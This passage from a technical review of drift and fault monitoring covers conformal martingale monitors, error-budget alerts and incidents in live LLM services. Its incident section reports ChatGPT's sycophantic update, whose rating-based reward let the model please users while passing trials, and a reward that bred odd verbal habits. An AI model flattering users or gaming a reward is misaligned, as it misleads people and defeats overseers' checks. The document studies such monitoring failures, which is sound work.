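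After *N* successes, the overall false alarm rate is guaranteed to be within 21/*N* of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000. In simulations, the rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% across the sets of tasks. The guarantee does not apply to each set of conditions separately, and when the lighting and the objects changed together, the false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. In one set of tasks, 77% of attempts failed under those conditions, leaving about 14 successes in a block of 60 attempts. Each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, so the monitor had little chance to adjust.

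The monitor also refits the last layer of its scoring network after each attempt. On the main set of simulated tasks, it gave an early alarm in 48% of failed attempts, compared with 39% for a version that didn't learn. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest successful attempt would have ended. The researchers chose this limit because failed attempts run until time is up, so a rule based on elapsed time alone could otherwise catch every failure in one set of tasks with 10% false alarms. An early alarm may still come after the robot has dropped the object.

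Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robots. After the task and the robot's control model changed, the learning monitor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the fixed version. They report no false alarm rate for these robots because each recorded stream had only five attempts for calibration. A 10% threshold needs at least nine successful attempts, according to Ding and colleagues' formula.

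## Guaranteed monitors replayed on recorded data without injected faults

Leong's null controls and the drift-detector test on census records used random samples, so they left out most of the autocorrelation of live data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran a conformal test martingale on recorded data in its original order, and it raised an alarm in every run. *The Premise Is the Problem*, a follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), explains why.

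### A system that monitors its own learning

Both studies use three forecasting models with frozen weights (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5). At every step, each model predicts the next 96 values of a series from the last 96. A small Kalman filter adapter then corrects the forecast. The adapter keeps learning by weighing each new observation against the filter's uncertainty.

The monitor reads the adapter's errors. Its score at each step is

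*s* = *e*₁²/*v*₁ + … + *e*₉₆²/*v*₉₆,

where *e*ₕ is the error *h* steps ahead and *v*ₕ is the variance that the adapter expects for it. The martingale ranks each score among the previous 250 and bets that new scores will rank high. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20, then restarts from 1. The adapter learns faster for the next 50 steps after an alarm, on the assumption that the data have changed. Han and colleagues call this self-monitored adaptation, because the same errors train the adapter and trigger its alarms.

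The researchers replayed five public streams: two of oil temperature in electrical transformers, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. The test periods were about 13,000 to 52,000 steps long.

### No more than 1 run in 60, then 135 out of 135

Han and Qu first checked the monitor's code on exchangeable synthetic scores, with no adapter involved. At most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm, where a 5% bound would allow three on average. On the recorded streams, all 135 runs raised at least one alarm, where a 5% bound would allow about seven such runs if the scores were exchangeable. The median first alarm came at step 460, and the runs had between 18 and 1,340 alarms each.

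The 135 runs come from testing three versions of the system with three forecasting models and three random seeds on the same five streams, so they are not independent evidence.

The monitor also differs from the textbook martingale, which ranks each score among all earlier ones and never restarts. Han and colleagues therefore replayed the saved scores from 180 runs through the textbook version, and it raised an alarm in every run. When they increased the original monitor's threshold from 20 to 100 million, it still raised an alarm in all 90 runs they tested.

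The researchers call these runs clean because they added no faults. But weather and electricity use change, and nobody has labelled the real changes in these streams, so some of the alarms may be correct. The results show that the 5% bound does not apply to these scores, but they don't give a false alarm rate.

When Han and colleagues shuffled the frozen models' errors over the whole run and let the adapter learn from the result, the textbook martingale raised an alarm in only 5 to 8 of 45 runs. The order of the errors must therefore have caused most of the alarms raised on the data in its original order. But shuffling removes real changes as well as autocorrelation, so it can't show which of them caused those alarms.

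### A noise estimate that was still settling

Han and Qu also ran the complete system on synthetic data that contained only a smooth pattern and independent noise. The system raised 33 to 42 alarms in each of the 60 runs, and the first alarm always came within 67 steps. The system's scores were not exchangeable, even though the data had not drifted.

To find the cause, Han and colleagues held parts of the system fixed one at a time. The eleven versions that kept learning the noise scale, an estimate of how noisy the observations are, each raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The eight versions that held the noise scale fixed each raised an alarm in one to three runs.

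The estimate started too high and was still falling when monitoring began. As it fell, the system divided the errors by smaller variances, so the average score rose from 90.2 in the first tenth of the run to 96.1 in the last. New scores tended to rank above older ones, as they would if the forecasts were getting worse.

The fixed noise scale was a much worse estimate, about three times the true value. But a constant error in the scale doesn't produce a trend in the scores, so it didn't distort the ranks. Letting the adapter learn for 2,000 steps instead of 500 before monitoring began also removed the alarms in all 60 runs.

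However, all 45 runs on the recorded streams still raised alarms with the noise scale held fixed, so something else must have caused them.

### Labels that share 95 of their 96 values

The forecast made at step 1 covers steps 2 to 97, and the next one covers steps 3 to 98, so their labels (the correct answers) share 95 of their 96 values.

A forecast of only three steps shows what this does to the scores. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, … be independent squared errors, each divided by its expected variance. If each error belongs to one time step and enters every score that covers that step, the scores are

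- *s*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃
- *s*₂ = *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄
- *s*₃ = *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅
- *s*₄ = *x*₄ + *x*₅ + *x*₆.

If each *x* has variance *w*, each score has variance 3*w*. Neighbouring scores share two terms, so their covariance is 2*w* and their correlation is 2/3. Scores two steps apart share one term and have a correlation of 1/3, and scores three steps apart share none. This is the pattern described earlier for moving averages. With 96 terms, the correlation at lag *k* is

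(96 − *k*)/96,

up to lag 96 and zero after that. It is 0.99 for neighbours and 0.5 at lag 48.

These scores are not exchangeable, because only nearby scores are correlated. A single large error contributes to 96 consecutive scores, and the martingale counts each one as new evidence. With the simple bet used earlier (ε = 0.5), four p-values of 0.04 in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 39, well above the threshold.

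Han and colleagues tested the effect of overlap alone with synthetic runs of 20,000 steps. In one version, each label had fresh noise. The other version was identical except that all labels came from a single noisy series, so they overlapped as real labels do. They tried both a scorer that knew the true forecast and noise level and an adapter that had to learn them. The table gives results for the textbook martingale. The first results column is a range because they repeated the replay with three sets of random numbers for breaking ties.

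| Scorer | Noise in the labels | Runs with an alarm, of 60 | Alarms when reading every 96th score | Alarms when reading as many consecutive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | Fresh | 2–3 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Knows the truth | Overlapping | 58–59 | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| Learns | Fresh | 1–2 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Learns | Overlapping | 54–55 | 0.3% | 71.9% |

Scores 96 steps apart share no values. Han and colleagues prove that keeping only every 96th score restores the guarantee for the scorer that has access to the truth. Their proof does not cover the learning adapter, because each of its scores still depends on all earlier labels through what it has learned.

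### Alarms without an adapter

The recorded streams also have sources of dependence other than overlap. To see how much the adapter contributed, Han and colleagues removed it and scored the frozen models' own errors. The textbook martingale raised an alarm in all 45 runs when the expected variances came from the training data, and in 39 when they came from the latest 250 errors.

They also scored each of the 96 forecast steps separately, so that no two scores shared a label value. With variances estimated from the latest errors, the monitors still raised an alarm on 69% of these streams. One reason is that forecasts made an hour apart, each for two days ahead, miss many of the same unexpected events. The typical lag-1 correlation of the models' errors was between 0.72 and 0.98, depending on the stream.

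The adapter clearly increased alarms only on the weather stream. There, the frozen models' errors triggered an alarm in three of nine runs when the variances came from recent errors, compared with all nine for the adapter's errors. ORCA, a different adapter, had alarms in all 45 runs even though it reduced forecast errors by about 14%.

Reading only every 96th score greatly reduced the alarms on the recorded streams. The textbook martingale raised an alarm on 3% to 4% of these thinned streams, compared with 63% to 67% of equally long stretches of consecutive scores. On the weather stream, the alarm rate after thinning was still 13% to 19%.

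When Han and colleagues ran the original monitor live on every 96th score, it raised an alarm in 10 or 11 of 45 runs, depending on when the labels arrived. Most of this improvement came from having fewer scores to check. The alarm rate fell only from 3.5 to 2.0 per thousand scores when labels arrived immediately, and from 4.0 to 3.3 when they arrived 96 steps late. The thinned monitor was also very slow, with a median delay of more than 8,000 steps after the researchers added a lasting shift to the labels.

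### Why a standard test for autocorrelation was misleading

An operator might hope to check for dependence before trusting the guarantee. The usual tool is the Ljung–Box test, which asks whether a series is white noise, meaning that it has no autocorrelation. From *n* readings, it combines the estimated correlations *r* at the first *m* lags:

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × (*r*₁²/(*n* − 1) + … + *r*ₘ²/(*n* − *m*)).

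For independent readings from one distribution, *Q* averages about *m*. A much larger value is evidence of autocorrelation.

With many readings, the test also detects correlations too small to matter. At 20,000 readings and a single lag, a correlation of 0.014 is significant at the 5% level. This may explain why the test found dependence in the p-values of 58 of the 60 synthetic runs in which the noise scale started at its true value, although the monitor raised an alarm in only two of them.

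The test can even report autocorrelation where there is none. Its cutoffs assume independent, identically distributed readings (Dalla, Giraitis and Phillips, 2020, *Robust Tests for White Noise and Cross-Correlation*). If calm and noisy periods alternate, the estimated correlations can vary more than the cutoffs allow, even though the true correlations are zero. In *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025), a test with an intended error rate of 10% wrongly reported autocorrelation in up to 31.6% of simulated series of this kind.

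On the weather stream, the test failed in the opposite way. It detected no autocorrelation in the adapter's one-step errors, with *Q* between 0.05 and 0.64 where white noise would average 10, yet the full system raised 115 to 277 alarms in each of these runs. One enormous error made *Q* this low. Suppose 1,000 readings have a variance of 1 and a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, and one reading is changed to 1,000. The sum of squares in the denominator of *r*₁ rises from about 1,000 to about a million, while the numerator changes far less, so the estimate falls from 0.5 to a few thousandths.

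A *Q* this far below its expected value is a warning that something is wrong. In *Robustness of the Ljung-Box Test and its Rank Equivalent*, Burns recommends applying the test to the ranks of the readings when extreme values are common, because ranking limits the influence of any single reading. Using ranks would help with the weather stream, but a series can pass any autocorrelation test and still not be exchangeable.

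### Replacing the detector and moving it

E-detectors also need fair bets, and the monitor's bets were not fair. An e-detector bounds the ARL instead of the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which may make it better suited to a long stream. Han and Qu built two e-detectors from the monitor's bets, one based on CUSUM and one on Shiryaev–Roberts, and replayed the saved p-values. Both raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold from 1,000 to 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, where an ARL of 10,000 would suggest about one to five.

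WATCH, which allows for expected changes in the inputs, did no better. In the replay by Han and colleagues, it raised an alarm in all 180 runs, including 141 where it did so before it had begun to adjust its weights.

A CUSUM whose threshold allowed for the long-run variance raised an alarm in 144 of the 180 runs. It did so in every run on four of the streams and in none on the fifth, which recorded transformer temperature. In simulations with independent data, the same method raised a false alarm in 11% of runs. The remaining alarms could therefore reflect real changes, or dependence that lasts longer than the correction assumed.

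An e-detector caught lasting label shifts more often when it monitored the frozen models' errors instead of the adapter's. When Han and colleagues added a lasting shift to the labels, the adapter learned it within 96 steps on four of the streams, and its scores fell back to roughly their old level or below. The frozen models' scores stayed 14 to 17 times as high as before the shift for at least 2,000 steps. An e-detector given every 96th score from the frozen models raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the shift. It caught none of the 45 shifts when given the adapter's scores.

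The frozen models' errors are also dependent, so this e-detector has no valid ARL guarantee. But the comparison shows that self-monitored adaptation has a basic weakness, because an adapter that learns a change quickly also removes the evidence of it from its own errors.

### When the response to an alarm does the damage

The false alarms mattered more because the response to them could do harm. Each alarm multiplied the adapter's uncertainty by four, increased a noise setting tenfold and changed how quickly the adapter forgot old data.

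A Kalman filter with a single estimate moves that estimate a fraction *P*/(*P* + *R*) of the way towards each new observation, where *P* is the variance of the estimate and *R* is the variance of the observation noise. With *P* = 1 and *R* = 3, the estimate moves a quarter of the way. One alarm raises *P* to 4 and the fraction to 57%. If another follows before *P* has fallen, *P* rises to 16 and the fraction to 84%. The adapter then makes a large correction for each new error, including errors that would soon have passed.

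Han and Qu traced this on the weather stream with TimesFM 2.5. For a period before step 18,536, the squared error without the monitor was 8 to 37, compared with less than 1 at most other times. The monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so each 50-step response restarted long before it finished. At step 18,536, the squared error reached about 9,800 without the monitor and 115,500 with it. The larger error at this step raised the average over the whole run from 0.36 to about 3. The frozen model with no adapter had an average error of 0.125.

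With the other two forecasting models, errors at the same step grew so large that Han and colleagues stopped all six runs. Quadrupling the uncertainty alone caused this, again in all six runs, but neither of the other two responses did so alone. When the researchers removed only the quadrupling from the full system, the number of runs stopped for this reason fell from 60 to 1 out of 450, including runs with corrupted labels.

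The most dramatic failures occurred only when the adapter received each 96-step label immediately, before most of its values could have been known. When labels arrived 96 steps late, as they would in practice, none of the nine uncorrupted weather runs had to be stopped. Even then, the system's average error was about 1.5 to 2.4 times as high with the monitor as without it. Late labels also made the adapter itself worse than no adapter for every combination of model and stream.

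A correct alarm doesn't show which response is right either. In one experiment with late labels, an alarm switched the system to the frozen model's forecast for 480 steps. The alarm looked the same whether the labels were temporarily wrong or the data had changed in a lasting way that the adapter needed to learn, but the switch cut the error by about 30% in the first case and doubled it in the second.

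The most useful protection against isolated bad labels was to limit or skip updates when an error was extreme, but this had no statistical guarantee. When spikes corrupted 5% of labels, the unprotected adapter's error more than quadrupled on two streams, while a fixed cutoff kept the increase to at most 5% on every stream. However, the cutoff treated about a third of uncorrupted steps as extreme, where theory predicted one in a thousand, and it often made the effects of longer-lasting faults much worse.

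### No theorem failed

These results are consistent with Ville's inequality because the bets were not fair. The martingale raised no alarm on exchangeable scores, and it correctly detected that the scores from the recorded streams were not exchangeable. Han and colleagues also restored the guarantee in a case where they could make the scores independent. The fault arguably lies in the operator's choice of null hypothesis rather than in the theory, because the aim was to detect harmful changes and not every departure from exchangeability.

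The guarantee is the main reason to prefer such a monitor to a simple threshold, but it holds only if the deployed system's scores satisfy its assumption. Han and Qu therefore recommend publishing raw alarm counts on data without added faults, along with a null control of the deployed system.

### What a null control can certify

Synthetic scores test the monitor's code. Running the complete system on synthetic data without drift can also reveal problems that come from the system's own learning, such as the unsettled noise scale. Neither control reproduces the autocorrelation of real data. Recorded data have that autocorrelation, but an alarm on them may be correct unless someone has established that nothing changed.

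The number of runs limits how precisely any control can estimate the false alarm rate. With one alarm in 60 independent runs, the rate per run could still be as high as 7.7% at the 95% confidence level. This figure applies only to runs of the tested length. Leong makes the same point about the safety-classifier monitor, and suggests either setting its threshold over the full period of intended use or dividing a fixed error allowance among all the martingales the monitor will ever start.

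Raising few alarms on data without injected faults does not show that a monitor can detect a change. Han and colleagues tried a bet that gains only when p-values are very small, and it raised an alarm in 5 of 90 recorded runs, close to the intended 5%. But by 60% of the way through each run, it had lost so much that even the most extreme scores possible would have needed about 1,500 steps or more to trigger an alarm.

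A conformal martingale may fail to detect some changes whatever betting strategy it uses. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change can leave the p-values uniform, even when the score uses full knowledge of the distribution before the change. An operator therefore also has to inject the kinds of change that matter and measure how often the monitor detects them.

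## Evidence from live services

Most evidence about alarms in live services comes from developers' accounts of incidents and from outsiders who repeatedly test the same service. Google recommends a simpler alarm for such services than the detectors described so far.

### Alerts on an error budget

A team that promises 99.9% successful requests over 30 days can let 0.1% fail, which is its error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by 0.1%, so a burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in exactly 30 days. At an error rate of 1%, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days.

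Google recommends paging an engineer when the service spends 2% of the budget in one hour. Thirty days have 720 hours, so

burn rate = 2% × 720 = 14.4,

which means an error rate of 1.44%. The alert requires the error rate to exceed this level over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The long window shows that the loss is large enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still going on. With only the long window, the alert could continue for almost an hour after a fix.

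Slower rules catch smaller, longer problems. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, gives the same thresholds for the first two rows.

| Response | Long window | Short window | Budget spent | Burn rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 14.4 | 1.44% |
| Page | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 6 | 0.6% |
| Ticket for later | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 3 | 0.3% |
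| Ticket for later | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 1 | 0.1% |

With steady traffic and no earlier errors, the one-hour rule takes 52 seconds to detect a total outage and about six minutes to detect a 15% error rate. A single burst shorter than 52 seconds doesn't page anyone, but repeated bursts add up in the long window. A rule that requires errors to stay high without a break can miss repeated bursts. In an example from Google, five-minute total outages every ten minutes never trigger a rule with a ten-minute requirement, although each outage uses almost 12% of the month's budget.

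Burn-rate alerts are also less reliable when traffic varies through the day. The budget counts requests, so an hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 2% of it only if traffic is average. At night, with a tenth of the average traffic, an hour at the same burn rate uses 0.2%. In the earlier example, one failure among ten night-time requests gives a burn rate of 100 and triggers a page. (Google's chapter gives 1,000, apparently by mistake.) Operators can add artificial requests to raise traffic, but these can hide the failures if they succeed while real requests fail.

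The rule has no stated false alarm probability, because its threshold is based on the loss the team will tolerate and not on how a healthy stream varies. Calculating that probability requires a model of how failures occur in a healthy service. Suppose a service gets 100 requests an hour and fails on 0.05% of them, half the allowed rate. Two failures within an hour trigger a page. This happens about 1.8 times a month if failures are independent, but 18 times if the same number of failures always come in pairs.

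These thresholds also don't transfer directly to the quality of a model's answers, where a target of 99.9% is often unrealistic. With a 90% target, the one-hour rule would raise an alert only if the error rate reached 144%, which is impossible.

### Faults that users noticed first

Some failures are easy to see in ordinary telemetry. OpenAI (2026) describes an outage on 4 March 2026, when an internal system carried out a large batch of queued infrastructure changes at once. Errors and latency rose, and the disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

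Faults that leave the service running but make its answers worse can last much longer. Three first-hand accounts describe seven such faults: Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers the 2026 cases.

| Product and fault | Start | First fix or reversal | Days |
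|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: compiler bug in choosing words | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| ChatGPT: sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
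| Claude Code: instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In the 2025 Claude incident, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and releases to small groups of users, but the evaluations did not detect the problem. Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback, and did not open an investigation until late August.

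The routing error first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that change.

A rough calculation shows why an overall quality score could miss this. Suppose 80% of answers are normally good, but only 70% of those from the wrong servers are. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that at three standard errors takes about 2.25 million graded answers. With 16% affected, it takes about 5,600. A separate score for the affected servers would need only 144.

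Routing was also "sticky": a user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore received far more bad answers than the overall rate implied. Anthropic has developed more sensitive quality evaluations and plans to run evaluations continuously on production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters in the output.

The 2026 faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got past a different set of checks. Anthropic reduced the tool's reasoning to make it faster, knowing from internal tests that answers would be slightly worse. It reversed the decision after users objected. A better detector would not have helped much, because Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind.

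An ordinary bug caused the deleted reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The company now runs a broad set for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and plans gradual releases for changes that might make answers worse. More of its staff will also use the same version as the public.

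### A warning before release

Of the three accounts, only the one about the sycophantic update to ChatGPT includes a clear warning before the damage. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update. The offline evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

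Another reason the user ratings were a poor check is that the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial judged the result by the same kind of ratings. A model that learns to please users can score well on both the reward and the trial. The adapters that Han and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, because they learned from the same errors that were supposed to reveal a fault.

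After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day. OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block launches over behavioural problems even when trial results looked good.

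Developers can also detect a change and not act on it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company checked GPT-5.1's verbal habits after complaints that the model was overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time. A larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted another analysis. By the time OpenAI found the cause, which involved a training reward that favoured such words, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested the new model. An alarm on the frequency of every word would have caught the first rise, but it would also have flagged many harmless changes in vocabulary.

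These reports can't show how often monitors catch faults or raise false alarms. Companies choose which incidents to publish, and Anthropic says that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. Companies seldom report false alarms or faults that a monitor catches before release, and they can't report faults that nobody noticed.

### Testing a service from outside

Outside tests avoid some of this selection because the researchers choose the services before they know whether anything will change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each one provider's version of one model. They sent the prompt "x", requested a single token, and recorded the log probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes several users' requests together.

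Every hour, the monitor compared the average log probabilities of the latest 24 readings with those of the previous 24. It flagged a change if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

The total monitoring time was 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. If the values had been independent and normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations would have given about 500 false alarms, and a limit of 12 would have given none. But neighbouring comparisons share most of their readings, so they are not independent. Chauvin and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the live rule, and they had no record of the true changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details.

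Running such a test hourly costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects changes to a model using only its replies. The method searches for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token, so the reply varies even at the setting that should always give the most likely token. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the old and new samples.

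The error bounds for this test assume independent replies. Even then, three new replies are too few for a single prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies agree by chance 25% of the time, causing a false alarm. The live monitor therefore averaged the difference over up to five prompts and flagged a change only when the average stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four days. This makes chance alarms much rarer but rules out a fast response. Over 23 days, the monitor found eight changes across 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice that the provider had redirected requests to a different model.

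Neither method shows whether a change makes answers worse. A test of the API would also have missed all three Claude Code faults, because they affected the product, not the API.

### Repeated benchmarks

Benchmarks measure quality more directly but need many more answers. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. A change in the pass rate is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 13.8 percentage points with 50 results, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. The instruction to write less was active for four days, in which the tracker would collect 200 results. The margin would then be about seven points, so a three-point drop would probably have gone unnoticed. Running a new 5% test every day would also produce about 18 false alarms a year with an unchanged model.

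Asking the same questions before and after a change makes the comparison more precise. *When LLMs get significantly worse (2026)* uses McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result changed. If the model is no worse, a changed result is at least as likely to be an improvement as a decline. Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, 60 go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by only 0.3 points, but if declines and improvements were equally likely, the probability of 60 or more declines out of 90 changes would be about 0.1%. With accuracy near 70%, the same fall would be less than half a standard error in a comparison that ignored the pairing. The paper reports that the test can detect drops as small as 0.3%. Running the test daily would still require a correction for repeated testing.

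### Whether repeated prompts are independent

All these calculations become less reliable if answers close together in time resemble each other. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months, collecting 6,930 answers. They report daily and weekly cycles that account for 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. If these cycles are real, a benchmark that runs at the same hour each day could give biased results.

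The paper's figures make the reported cycles doubtful. It tested about 87 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so around four would pass by chance, and six did. The variance of the ten-answer averages is also close to what independent answers would give. Single answers have a reported standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The paper's figures imply an actual variance of about 0.0069. Real cycles of the reported size would have raised it to about 0.0080.

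The answers in this experiment were therefore probably close to independent, though a single question can't show whether the same is true of other tasks. *Agents of Discovery (2025)* also found fairly stable average scores when it tested GPT-4.1 over five days, but responses were faster at the weekend, so a latency monitor may need a weekly baseline even if a quality monitor doesn't.

Independence on ordinary days also doesn't guarantee independence during a fault. With sticky routing like Anthropic's, a tester who sends every prompt in one session could reach only healthy servers, or only faulty ones, no matter how many prompts they send.
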